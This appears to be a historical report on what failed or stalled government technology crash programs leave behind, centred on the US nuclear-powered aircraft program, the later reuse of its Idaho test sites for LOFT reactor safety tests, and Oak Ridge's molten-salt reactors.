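# What Failed or Stalled Technology Crash Programs Leave Behind: Budgets, Facilities and Safety Rules

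## What a crash program is and how to judge what it left

A crash program is a publicly funded effort to reach one technical goal unusually fast, with priority over ordinary spending and often over ordinary procedure. The phrase comes from American military research around the Second World War. In 1940, the US Army's Signal Corps Laboratories built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, bypassing normal purchasing channels. Governments have since launched crash programs for weapons, spacecraft, reactors and computers. Some reached their goal, while others missed it but still left behind offices with budgets, buildings, trained engineers, safety rules, and contaminated ground that somebody has to look after for decades.

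A crash program differs from other large programs in its urgency. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran American research on radar, penicillin and, at first, the atomic bomb. The agency could review a proposal within a week, and it chose contractors for speed and quality ahead of cost. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. These practices make sense in a war, but they are expensive if the goal turns out to be wrong.

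The two most often cited crash programs both worked. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946 for about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, cost about $98 billion in the same dollars over fourteen years. In their peak years, they took 1 percent and 2.2 percent of federal spending, respectively. Each had a single goal that anybody could check, and the government was its own customer, so neither program had to find buyers on a market. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, add that each program ended when it reached its goal. They think the two programs are the wrong models for problems like climate change, where private firms and many other parties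 decide whether to use the new technology.

Politicians use the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models regardless. Mission framing means describing a technology effort as a national mission with a single goal, usually by comparing it to one of these programs. Nixon invoked both in his address of 7 November 1973. Facing an Arab oil embargo, he promised that by 1980 the United States would meet its energy needs from its own sources, "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". In 1980 the country still imported large amounts of oil. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal energy research had at least three, sometimes conflicting, goals and that its customers were private companies. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found that calls for "a new Manhattan Project"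 were rare during the Cold War and multiplied after it. People have called for one on cancer, thorium reactors, nutritional supplements and now frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day.

Five efforts that missed their goals or fell far behind make good cases: the nuclear-powered aircraft, the molten-salt reactor that grew out of it, the Strategic Defense Initiative against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Computing Initiative for machine intelligence, and the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes. All of them spent large amounts of public money and left extensive records. The breeder fits the word "crash" least well because several countries pursued it for decades. The selection also favors famous programs, since historians are unlikely to have studied one that closed quietly and left nothing.

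### How programs end

A program has failed if it did not reach its goal. It has stalled if work continues far behind plan. It has been cancelled if the sponsor ended it, even if its hardware was running well. A program can fit more than one of these labels.

Programs end mainly because the physics or engineering doesn't work, the need disappears (for instance, because a rival weapon does the same job), the economics change, or the politics change. Often several of these causes combine. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed energy projects too risky for industry to build alone, closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes its closure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative trouble and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. One way to identify the main cause is to ask which one, if reversed, would have kept the program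 alive. If oil had stayed expensive, Congress might well have kept the corporation even under an unfriendly president. That makes price the best candidate, though this can't be tested.

The reason a program failed or stalled probably affects what survives it. If the engineering fails, the hardware may be worthless while the engineers' skills stay useful. A program that ends for political reasons leaves supporters who may revive it under another name. Both claims are guesses that still need to be checked against the cases.

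### Four American institutions

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency Congress created in 1946, took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Commission the job of regulating them, so the same body promoted reactors and judged their safety. Doubts about that arrangement hastened its end, according to the Department of Energy's own short history. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to an Energy Research and Development Administration. Three years later Congress folded the research agency into the new Department of Energy.

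The national laboratories are the Department of Energy's seventeen large research sites, and contractors such as universities and companies run all but one of them for the government. The arrangement dates from the atomic bomb project, when the government wanted control over bomb material but also wanted academic scientists and industrial managers, as the department's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) explains. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, notes that federal rules allow contract terms of up to five years, renewable after a review, and that one laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has operated under the same contract since 1964. The rules favor long relationships so that the laboratories can attract and keep good people. As a result, a laboratory usually outlives any program it works on, and its managers then have a staff to pay and a reason to find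 new work. Members of Congress have complained about this "mission creep". This report uses "mission substitution" to mean that an organization survives by adopting a new goal after its sponsor drops the old one.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a small part of the Defense Department created in 1958, has no laboratories of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) credits its funding with contributions to stealth, precision-guided missiles and the internet. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of Strategic Computing, DARPA's program managers choose researchers at universities and companies and award grants largely on their own judgment. So when DARPA drops a goal, it has no permanent laboratory staff to keep busy.

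The General Accounting Office, which Congress renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, audits federal programs for Congress. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created it, and *Acquisition in World War II* calls it a "genuine player" in military purchasing. Its auditors often examine a program while it is still receiving money, so their reports are a useful check on what the managers were promising at the time.

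### Six things that can survive

The same six questions apply to every program.

| What to look for | What counts |
|---|---|
| Budget lines | Money that a legislature still votes for the program or for a successor program, meaning a later one that takes over its money, staff, buildings or contracts |
| Organizations | Agencies, offices and contractors that outlive the goal |
| Facilities | Laboratories, test sites and factories still in use, for whatever purpose |
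| People and skills | Trained staff, and knowledge that others go on using |
| Safety norms | Rules, standard tests or settled practices that limit how people build or use a hazardous technology, whether or not they are law |
| Cleanup liabilities | The legal and financial duty to make sites, fuel and waste safe after the program ends |

The list can first be applied to a success, the Manhattan Project, which ended in 1946 and left something in nearly every row. Its organization passed through the agencies described above, and Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are still national laboratories. Later work at the Atomic Energy Commission supplied data for radiation protection standards, according to the Department of Energy's *History*. The cleanup continues. Eric Boyle, the department's chief historian, told the Department of Energy (2025) that over two-thirds of the department's budget in recent years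 has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, from looking after the stockpile to research and environmental cleanup.

The government dissolved the wartime research office after the war, but Gross and Sampat conclude that its work appears to have trained a generation of researchers and research managers. Two laboratories it funded, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, are still running.

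So successful programs also leave things behind, including laboratories. The more interesting question is whether failure changes the mix of what a program leaves, for example by leaving a cleanup bill without a budget to pay it.

### Measuring the money

Budgets are the easiest of the six to count, and they can be summarized in one number, the share of peak budget retained. This is the budget of a program and its named successors some years after the peak, divided by the peak budget, in constant dollars.

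In an invented example, a program's budget peaks at 100 in constant dollars. The sponsor cancels it, and five years later the office that took over its contracts has a budget of 30 in the same dollars, so the share retained is 30 percent. If prices rose 40 percent in those five years, the office's budget in current dollars would be 42, and comparing that with the peak of 100 would overstate the share as 42 percent.

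Deciding what counts as a successor is harder. Suppose that 12 of the office's 30 pays for work that a different agency was already doing before a merger, and only 5 still goes toward the original goal. Suppose also that another agency took over the old test site and many of the engineers, and spends 25 there.

| What counts as the successor | Calculation | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| The office that took over the contracts | 30 / 100 | 30% |
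| That office, minus the work that came in with the merger | (30 − 12) / 100 | 18% |
| That office plus the agency now using the test site | (30 + 25) / 100 | 55% |
| Only spending on the original goal | 5 / 100 | 5% |

The same accounts can give a share anywhere from 5 to 55 percent, depending on which successors are counted, so a share means very little unless whoever quotes it names them.

When a successor's budget is compared with a program's peak budget, both have to cover the same activities. In fiscal year 1966, the peak of the Apollo years, NASA had $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If all of NASA were counted as Apollo's successor, Apollo would appear to have retained 150 percent of its peak budget in the peak year itself.

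The date of measurement also matters. Wellerstein writes that the expensive Manhattan Project infrastructure declined after the war and that the American nuclear program languished until the late 1940s. A measurement in 1947 would miss the recovery that followed. A low share does not prove failure either. The Congressional Research Service found that the budgets of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy research of the 1970s all rose and fell quickly.

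### Reactor basics

The aircraft, the molten-salt reactor and the breeder all depend on the same basic physics. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If some of those neutrons split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows. A reactor is critical when each split leads, on average, to exactly one more, so the power holds steady. This is the normal running condition for a reactor. The reaction dies away if each split leads to fewer than one more on average, and the power grows if it leads to more than one.

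Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself but can absorb a neutron and turn, over several days, into plutonium-239, which can. Plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and this double use is an issue for breeder programs everywhere. Breeding is difficult because each split releases only two or three neutrons. One has to cause the next split, and more than one has to make new fuel. The rest must cover the neutrons that leak out or are absorbed by the steel and the coolant.

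The coolant is the fluid that carries heat out of the reactor's core to do useful work. It can be water, a gas, a liquid metal such as sodium, or a molten salt, and the choice affects almost everything else in the design. The coolant must keep removing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and still give off heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power. If the cooling fails, that heat can melt the fuel and let the fission products escape. Fission products are also a major reason that used fuel needs careful handling long after a program closes and that a running reactor needs thick shielding. The weight of that shielding is a very serious problem for an aircraft but matters little for a power station.

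## The nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946 to 1961, and the reuse of its test sites

From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, without building a prototype or flying any aircraft on nuclear power. The appeal was that such a bomber could, in principle, take off from the middle of the United States, fly a roundabout route to any target in the world and return without refueling. In the Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion program, the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the reactor and its shield, the Air Force paid for nearly everything else, and the Navy paid for some studies of its own. The General Accounting Office (GAO) audited the program after it closed.

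In 1948 a group of experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that some version of nuclear flight was probably achievable with enough money and people. *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2000), by Susan Stacy, a historian of the Idaho test site, reports that they also expected the work to take at least a billion dollars and fifteen years, by which time guided missiles might have made the aircraft obsolete. Their cost estimate was about right, and missiles did make the aircraft obsolete.

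### Two engine designs and the weight of the shield

A jet engine compresses air, heats it and expels it from the back through a turbine that drives the compressor. An ordinary engine heats the air by burning fuel. The program's engineers wanted to use a reactor instead, and they worked on two ways of moving its heat into the air.

General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the compressor pushes air straight through the reactor's core, where the fuel heats it, and then on to the turbine and the nozzle. This design takes few parts, but air absorbs heat poorly, so a huge amount of it must pass over a large area of hot fuel, which makes the core big. The exhaust is also radioactive, because argon and dust in the air absorb neutrons in the core and damaged fuel leaks fission products into the stream.

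Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the core to an exchanger. A second loop of liquid metal carries the heat from there to radiators inside the jet engine, which heat the air. Liquid metal absorbs heat far better than air does, so the core can be smaller, and the exhaust stays clean because the air doesn't pass through the core. But the aircraft needs pumps and pipes full of very hot metal that must not leak. In November 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission noted that nobody had ever used the chosen coolant, lithium, in a reactor, and that the alloy meant to hold it was still under development. After eight years in the program, Pratt & Whitney had never built or operated a reactor.

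Both designs needed a shield to keep the crew alive. Stopping gamma rays takes a dense material such as lead, while stopping neutrons takes a hydrogen-rich one such as water. The shield has to be about as thick around a small core as around a large one of the same power, so the size of the core largely decides the shield's weight. For example, a one-meter layer of water would weigh about 14 tonnes around a spherical core one meter across and about 29 tonnes around one two meters across, not counting any metal to stop the gamma rays. The shield tank on General Electric's first test reactor held 4,100 gallons of treated water, or about 15 tonnes. The whole test assembly weighed eighty tons, though its builders weren't trying to save weight.

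The obvious way to shrink the core was to run it hotter, so that each piece of fuel gave up more heat. That required fuel that could survive temperatures above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit for long periods in a stream of air, and nobody had such a material when the work began. The weight problem was therefore largely a materials problem. To save more weight, the designers split the shield, putting some of it around the reactor and the rest around the crew, who sat as far forward as possible. This exposed the rest of the aircraft to strong radiation, and finding out whether tires, oils, insulation and electronics could withstand it became a large research effort of its own.

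### Eight goals in nine years

The program spent its first five years on feasibility studies. GAO counted eight different objectives between April 1952 and March 1961, each lasting about thirteen months on average.

| Period | Goal | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 to May 1953 | Fly a test aircraft, the X-6, in late 1956 | The National Security Council judged that national security did not require the program |
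| May 1953 to November 1954 | Research on reactors and parts, with no flight date | The Air Force declared an urgent need for a nuclear bomber |
| November 1954 to December 1956 | Weapon System 125-A, a bomber able to make a supersonic dash | The predicted weight rose and the predicted range of the dash fell |
| January to March 1957 | An experimental engine, with no flight planned | Members of Congress pressed for a definite objective |
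| April 1957 to February 1958 | An experimental engine, with a first flight in 1963 or 1964 | President Eisenhower refused to rush an early flight |
| March to October 1958 | A militarily useful subsonic aircraft | The Air Force wrote a more specific requirement |
| October 1958 to July 1959 | A bomber that stayed in the air for long periods and launched missiles | The Defense Department refused to pay for flight testing |
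| July 1959 to March 1961 | Better reactors first, then a flight in the mid-1960s | President Kennedy ended the program |

The planned date of the first flight kept slipping. In 1952 the Air Force planned to fly in 1956 or 1957, four or five years later. In mid-1956 the program office expected a first flight in about 1960, and by April 1957 the date was late 1963 or 1964. In July 1960, eight years after the 1952 plan, the office approved a plan for a first flight in mid-1965, still five years away.

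GAO's auditors at least partly blamed the changes of goal, because they did not believe such a complex program could succeed efficiently without some stability in its objectives. They also found that the Defense Department took more than two years to tell the Commission whether it wanted a nuclear aircraft at all. The department largely agreed. But the auditors said that judging whether each change was justified was outside their scope, and that nobody could measure precisely what the changes had cost. Their finding of bad management doesn't show that good management would have produced an aircraft.

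The Air Force said its goal kept changing because estimates of what the technology could do kept changing. That is at least half true. The 1953 cut was mostly about budgets, but the largest goal, Weapon System 125-A, collapsed because detailed design work showed that the available materials couldn't deliver the performance, and keeping the goal fixed would not have made the shield lighter.

Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, wrote in July 1959 that only a very small fraction of the roughly $900 million spent had gone into developing a high-performance reactor. Most of it had gone into materials that could fly soonest, jet machinery, buildings that only a flight program would need, and tests on things like tires. He thought the resulting engine was at least four years from flight and could "just barely fly". If York was right, the program's most damaging habit was hurrying toward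 a flight before the reactor was good enough, and it kept that habit through most of its changes of goal.

### Three reactors on a railway car

The reactor tests took place at the Commission's National Reactor Testing Station, in the desert of eastern Idaho. General Electric wanted secrecy and distance, so it built its own complex, Test Area North, in the station's far northeast corner. Engineers mounted the reactor and the jet engines on a railway dolly, and a driver in a shielded locomotive hauled them from a workshop to an outdoor test pad. Operators ran the three tests, called Heat Transfer Reactor Experiments, from a concrete bunker under fourteen feet of earth.

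The first showed that a reactor could run a jet engine. It reached criticality on 4 November 1955. Stacy and INEEL's *Historical American Engineering Record* (2005), a detailed account of the Idaho laboratory's buildings published as the laboratory was demolishing them, both date the first run on nuclear heat alone to 30 December. But INEEL also gives the reactor's power that day as 60 watts, far too little to run a jet engine, so either the figure or the date is wrong. GAO says the engine ran on reactor heat alone in January 1956, which seems the safer date. The test also produced more gamma radiation than the designers had expected, which meant more shielding and therefore more weight.

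For the second experiment, machinists cut an eleven-inch-wide hole through the middle of the same reactor so that engineers could expose samples of fuel and metal to temperatures of up to 2,800 degrees. The aircraft needed this materials research, which pushed the work toward ceramics. The third experiment came closest to an aircraft engine, though it was still mounted on a railway car. It lay horizontally, had a flight-type shield and drove two jet engines, which it started without any chemical fuel at the end of 1960. General Electric designed a hangar for the eventual aircraft on the assumption that it would weigh at least 600,000 pounds.

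Convair, the aircraft maker, modified a B-36 bomber to carry a small reactor, which first ran in the air in September 1955. The bomber flew on its ordinary engines while the crew measured how well the reactor's shielding worked. It made 47 flights, the last in March 1957.

The radioactive exhaust from the Idaho tests was a public concern, and the Commission's local health officers controlled it strictly. They limited General Electric to a tenth of the radiation exposure normally allowed off the site, and they could stop a run if the wind was wrong. An Air Force captain used to telephone John Horan, the head of health and safety, to say that the flag outside his window was blowing in the right direction. Horan would answer that the wind was different at 150 feet, where the exhaust came out. In December 1958 the Commission refused to let anyone test-fly a nuclear aircraft from any of its sites,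 although the Air Force had already spent about $780,000 on plans and designs for a flight base in Idaho. The Commission also promoted reactors, but its safety side won several of these disputes, probably in part because the eager customer was a different agency.

### Kennedy's message and the auditors' bill

Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved the program's funds and limited it to one of the two engines without naming which. On 28 March 1961 (some accounts say 26 March), Kennedy sent Congress a message that ended work on both engines and the airframe. He said the program had taken fifteen years and about a billion dollars, and that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote". He also said a first experimental flight would take at least another billion. According to Stacy, the program's supporters were promising a flight in 1963 for less than a fifth of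 that. Kennedy's estimate deserves more trust, given the program's record on flight dates.

The failure to build a light reactor with good performance was enough to end the program, but even a nuclear bomber that worked might have been in trouble. Missiles had taken over much of the bomber's job by 1961, and in the same message Kennedy cut back the B-70, a fast bomber that burned ordinary fuel. The missiles also made it very hard to argue for another attempt at a nuclear-powered aircraft.

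Over 7,000 contractor employees were working on the program when it ended. GAO put the total cost to June 1961 at about $1,040 million, of which $839 million was operating cost and $201 million was facilities and equipment. The Air Force paid $518 million, the Commission $508 million and the Navy $14 million. About $17 million was spent on buildings and equipment that were never or barely used for their intended purpose. The largest items were the Idaho hangar complex, at $8.1 million, and a laboratory in Connecticut for testing radiators, at $6.3 million. Another $3 million paid for designs that nobody used.

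The $17 million is about 8 percent of the facilities bill, less than one might expect from a program that never built its aircraft. The Air Force replied that the buildings had become only "temporarily useless", which turned out to be correct for the Idaho hangar.

The Commission replied to the auditors that the program had advanced reactor technology, especially in high-temperature materials and shielding, and that this work and the buildings had become the basis of much of its research on reactors for spacecraft. It also said that nobody could calculate how much time or money this had saved. The Commission had an obvious interest in claiming a benefit that nobody could measure, but some of the work did carry over. Pratt & Whitney's lithium-cooled reactor moved into a space power project called SNAP-50, and the Commission's budget for fiscal 1962 included about $19.9 million for successor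 research, of which $13.3 million was for a reactor experiment at Pratt & Whitney and $6.6 million was for high-temperature materials, most of it at General Electric.

A congressional committee put the program's spending in early 1959 at $150 million a year. If that was the peak, and if the program's successors were the two research lines in the fiscal 1962 budget, about 13 percent of the peak budget remained one year after the cancellation. A higher peak or an adjustment for inflation would lower that share. Counting all the Commission's work on space reactors would raise it, but much of that work had begun separately.

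The space work also kept some of the people employed. Idaho's governor warned Kennedy that losing 500 jobs would be a disaster for the state, and asked for replacement research. Jay Kunze, a physicist who had joined General Electric in 1959 and had a new baby and a new house, recalled being "scared stiff". The company kept about a hundred people in Idaho, who moved on to reactors for space power and rockets. This is mission substitution, but the new missions did not last either. NASA put its plans for a crewed flight to Mars on hold, and the space reactor work at Test Area North closed down in the early 1970s.

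### Connecticut, Texas and Georgia

Outside Idaho, a site's fate depended largely on who else wanted it. The government had spent about $68 million on the Connecticut Aircraft Nuclear Engine Laboratory, near Middletown, a third of the program's total spending on facilities. The laboratory stayed open for a few years after 1961 for work on the lithium-cooled reactor, although its radiator laboratory, finished only as a shell, was idle in October 1962. Pratt & Whitney later switched the site to ordinary jet engines, which it still builds there.

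Convair ran small test reactors on part of its bomber plant property in Fort Worth, Texas. The plant also had plenty of other business, and Lockheed Martin now builds the F-35 fighter there. The plant predates the nuclear aircraft program, so its current use is hardly a legacy of that program.

The Georgia Nuclear Laboratory had the weakest prospects. Lockheed bought about 10,000 acres of woodland near Dawsonville and donated them for the project. Construction began in August 1956, but four months later the Air Force cancelled the weapon system that the laboratory was meant to serve, and the plan was cut from $28 million to $14 million. Lockheed used a reactor there to irradiate aircraft parts and test how a nuclear bomber's radiation would affect them. A second reactor, bought for shielding research at a cost of about $952,000, never ran as a unit and was used for spare parts. Two bridges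 and almost six miles of road led to a facility that was never built. By October 1960 the whole laboratory was on standby.

After the reactor work in Georgia ended, the city of Atlanta bought the land in the early 1970s for a second airport, which it never built. The tract is now part of Dawson Forest, which is open to hikers and hunters and managed by people who had nothing to do with the reactor. Surveys found radioactive contamination there after officials had declared the land clean. The quantities are tiny compared with those at the weapons plants, but the case shows that a cleanup liability can remain after it has been officially closed.

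### Test Area North without an airplane

The Idaho buildings stood on a working reactor test site, and its managers continued to have experiments that needed a remote location and thick walls.

In the mid-1960s engineers reused the outdoor engine test pad to find out for NASA what would happen if a satellite carrying a small reactor, called SNAP-10A, fell back to Earth. On 1 April 1964, after several postponements to wait for the right weather, like those of the jet engine runs, they put one of these reactors in a tank on an old aircraft-program railway car and used explosives to let water rush in, as if it had crashed into the sea. The reactor destroyed itself in a fireball. This was reassuring, because a reactor that kept running under water would have built up more and more fission products. In January 1966 they destroyed another to imitate a crash on land, too late to affect the SNAP-10A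 launch that NASA and the Air Force had carried out in April 1965. The pad had no further use after these tests, and around 1999 demolition crews brought down its exhaust stack with explosives.

Two other buildings were reused for reactor projects that the Commission later suspended or dropped. In the low-power test building, General Electric ran a small experimental version of the 630-A, a reactor meant for cargo ships. It first went critical in 1962, and the Commission suspended the project at the end of 1964 because the fuel would have cost too much over a ship's life. In the building next door, General Atomics drained two deep pools where engineers had tested shielding and began installing the Experimental Beryllium Oxide Reactor, a gas-cooled design for cheap electricity. Workers accidentally got about fifty gallons of oil into the cooling pipes, and traces were still turning up months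 later. The reactor's 57-ton lid was also too heavy for the crane above it, which could lift only 50 tons. The Commission dropped the project in December 1966, before the reactor had been fueled, because it had decided to concentrate on breeder reactors.

The first round of reuse at Test Area North produced some useful crash data, but it also included two more reactors that were cancelled. Empty shielded buildings attract people who want to build a reactor on a tight budget, whether or not their idea is good.

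The main workshop, designed to service a nuclear bomber, was the most successfully reused. It contained the Hot Shop, a very large shielded room where workers behind thick windows used cranes and remote-controlled arms to take apart radioactive engines. INEEL writes that the building was never vacant. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, the country's worst power reactor accident, melted much of a reactor core, the Department of Energy sent the debris there for study and storage. The last shipment arrived in 1990. After negotiating with the state of Idaho, the department later moved the debris to dry storage elsewhere on the site.

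No nuclear aircraft ever entered the hangar. For some years it housed the generators and batteries for a large safety experiment next door, and then it became a factory for tank armor made from depleted uranium, the uranium-238 left over after enrichment. The factory was still operating in 2005, while the buildings around it were being demolished.

### What the Loss-of-Fluid Test measured

The large safety experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), the main reason to think the aircraft program left something of value to the public. In the 1960s, electric companies began ordering reactors of 1,000 megawatts and more, often near cities. If a main cooling pipe broke, heat from the fission products could still melt the fuel. The reactors had emergency pumps to flood the core, but nobody had tested whether the water would reach it in time.

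In 1963 Phillips Petroleum, which ran the Idaho site for the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed testing the effects of a pipe break on a real 50-megawatt reactor. Construction began in 1964. The project was due to finish by the winter of 1968 with a deliberate accident, in which operators would break the pipe, disconnect the emergency systems and observe the results. Funding then ran out. Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the Commission, suspended the design work in 1967. He doubted the quality of the components and thought money should go into preventing meltdowns rather than studying them. Some of the Commission's regulators doubted that results from a small reactor would apply to big ones. The containment building was finished after 1970 and sat empty.

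Work resumed after new leadership at the Commission took safety research away from Shaw, and by then the engineers had a better plan. They redesigned the reactor so that it could go through many accidents. The tests worked like this:

1. Before the test, analysts ran computer programs, which they called codes, to predict how hot the fuel would get and when the emergency water would arrive.
2. Operators ran the reactor with two cooling loops. One stood in for the three undamaged loops of a commercial plant, and the other contained special valves that imitated a broken pipe.
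3. They opened the valves. The pressure fell, the hot water flashed into steam, and the mixture rushed out into a holding tank that kept it off the floor.
4. Emergency cooling water flowed in while instruments recorded temperatures, pressures and flows.
5. The analysts compared the measurements with the predictions and corrected the codes where they had gone wrong.

LOFT's main product was the codes. Regulators had to rely on calculations for the big commercial reactors because nobody would break a plant's pipes as a test, and LOFT let them check those calculations against a real nuclear core. For the first nuclear test, in December 1978, the codes predicted that the core would reach 1,350 degrees Fahrenheit and that emergency cooling would take effect within 90 seconds. The water arrived in 44 seconds and the core stayed at or below 1,000 degrees.

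The Three Mile Island accident happened three and a half months later. Its leak was small and came from a relief valve that had stuck open. LOFT's managers turned to small leaks, which had received less attention than large ones. In 1983 a group of ten countries took over the sponsorship. Their last test, in 1985, deliberately melted a bundle of fuel and traced where the fission products went. Accounts of the program often give a total of 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, but INEEL counts 34 nuclear tests, 26 under American sponsorship and eight under the international group.

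### How much of this reached the rules

The main tightening of American emergency-cooling rules came before the LOFT reactor ran, so its tests could not have shaped it. In 1970 and 1971 the same laboratory used Semiscale, a smaller rig with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, and found that after certain breaks steam pressure could stop the emergency water from reaching the core. The industry and many regulators had assumed otherwise. After hearings, the Commission adopted stricter interim criteria, then replaced them with a permanent rule that took effect in 1974, more than four years before LOFT's first nuclear test. The rule capped the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200 degrees and required companies to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their calculations.

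LOFT had a better claim to have influenced the 1988 revision of the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, began to allow realistic calculations as an alternative to the pessimistic ones, provided that companies accounted for the uncertainty. Regulators could only accept this if they trusted the codes, and LOFT was a large part of the evidence that the codes worked on a real core. Semiscale and test rigs in other countries also contributed, and LOFT's share of the credit can't really be separated out. The revision loosened the requirements on plant owners, because the tests suggested that the old assumptions had been more cautious than necessary. INEEL counts this relief among LOFT's achievements. It is better to know the margin than to guess it, but whether the change improved safety depends on what companies did with the extra margin.

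The aircraft program's safety benefit was almost entirely unintended. Nobody planning a nuclear bomber in 1952 was thinking about pipe breaks in power stations. LOFT grew out of other test series, unrelated to aircraft, in which Idaho engineers had been deliberately wrecking reactors since the 1950s. It would probably have gone ahead in Idaho without the hangar complex, at a somewhat higher cost.

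LOFT's designers planned to roll the reactor along the old four-rail track to the Hot Shop between tests, and they fitted its containment building with a 200-ton door to let it through. The redesign then added so much piping that moving the reactor became impractical, and it never left the building once it began operating. LOFT mainly benefited from the bomber program's buried control room, a place to put its generators, and a first-class workshop for radioactive parts.

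The buildings suited their later uses partly because of their design. General Electric expected years of aircraft tests, so it told its architects to use large safety margins and left plenty of room for expansion. A bunker that protects people from a radioactive bomber also protects them from a reactor accident. Ownership probably mattered more than design. The Commission owned the buildings and the surrounding land, and the laboratory next door was looking for a remote place for dangerous work, whereas the reactor site in the Georgia woods had no neighbor with that need.

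## The molten-salt reactor that outlived the aircraft

While General Electric and Pratt & Whitney worked on engines for the nuclear bomber, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee worked on a reactor with liquid fuel. The laboratory began in 1949, at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, and ran a small reactor of this kind in 1954 and a larger civilian one from 1965 to 1969. It then lost its funding for the work, and the cleanup of the second reactor's fuel is still unfinished. Several American companies are now working on molten-salt reactors.

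Most reactors use solid fuel, but a molten-salt reactor runs on uranium dissolved in molten fluoride salts, which a pump circulates through the core. Blocks of graphite or beryllium oxide in the core slow the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so the chain reaction runs only while the salt is among the blocks. The hot salt then passes through a heat exchanger, where it heats a second fluid, and returns to the core. The salt stays far below its boiling point, so the pipes need very little pressure. If it overheats, it expands, some of the fuel leaves the core, and the power falls without anyone adjusting the controls.

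*Design Report on the Aircraft Reactor Test* (Fraas and Savolainen, 1956) lists the requirements for an aircraft engine: several hundred megawatts from a core a few feet across, and air heated above 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit. Solid fuel has to pass its heat to a coolant inside the core through a delicate lattice of thin surfaces, whereas liquid fuel carries its own heat out. The designers could therefore wrap the heat exchanger around the reactor and put both inside one compact shield. This was a big attraction because the shield's weight was the program's worst problem. Ground crews could also drain and refill the fuel, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and makes a reactor hard to restart, would bubble out of the liquid.

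### Nine days in November 1954

The Aircraft Reactor Experiment went critical on 3 November 1954 with about 33 pounds of uranium-235. It ran for 221 hours, until the evening of 12 November, the last 74 of them at up to 2.5 megawatts. The fuel reached a steady 1,580°F and briefly 1,620°F. The reactor produced about 96 megawatt-hours of heat in total, which a large modern power reactor produces in about two minutes.

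The reactor was very stable and adjusted to the demand for heat almost by itself. No more than 5 percent of the xenon stayed in the fuel. The pipes, made of the nickel alloy Inconel, survived 462 hours of hot salt, mostly at little or no power. An aircraft reactor would have had to last 500 to 1,000 hours. Operators sometimes wore gas masks because of a gas leak that nobody ever found. Ramana (2022), in *Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s*, a critical history, adds that some officials wanted to run the reactor longer but others worried about an overheating component. The component failed five days later and released radioactive gas into the reactor compartment.

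Oak Ridge went on to design a 60-megawatt successor, but interest in the airplane was falling off by 1956.

### A power station instead of a bomber

Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director, wanted to use the salt technology for civilian power, and in 1956 he hired H. G. MacPherson from Union Carbide to lead the work. MacPherson's *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985) describes the civilian program as the old military one with a few changes of emphasis. The civilian program inherited the staff and the research already under way, and the Commission gave it $2 million a year. This was a nearly pure case of mission substitution, five years before Kennedy cancelled the aircraft.

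In 1959 a Commission task force compared three liquid-fuel reactors to eliminate some of them, and it judged molten salt the most likely to work. MacPherson then heard a rumor that the Commission's reactor chief would pay for a few "quick and dirty" experiments at under a million dollars each. He wrote a proposal that night and estimated the cost at $4.18 million. The Commission accepted it, and the estimate had doubled by the time the engineers finished the detailed design. They kept the reactor to 10 megawatts partly because the accounting rules let them build one of that size without asking for a separate capital appropriation.

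The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE) was installed in a building originally built for the aircraft project. The reactor started on 1 June 1965 and shut down on 12 December 1969. Its fuel flowed through graphite. It made no electricity and reached only about 8 megawatts of heat because the designers had miscalculated how well the system would shed heat. In 1968 the staff replaced the uranium-235 in the salt with uranium-233, which is made from thorium, and the MSRE became the first reactor to run on that fuel alone.

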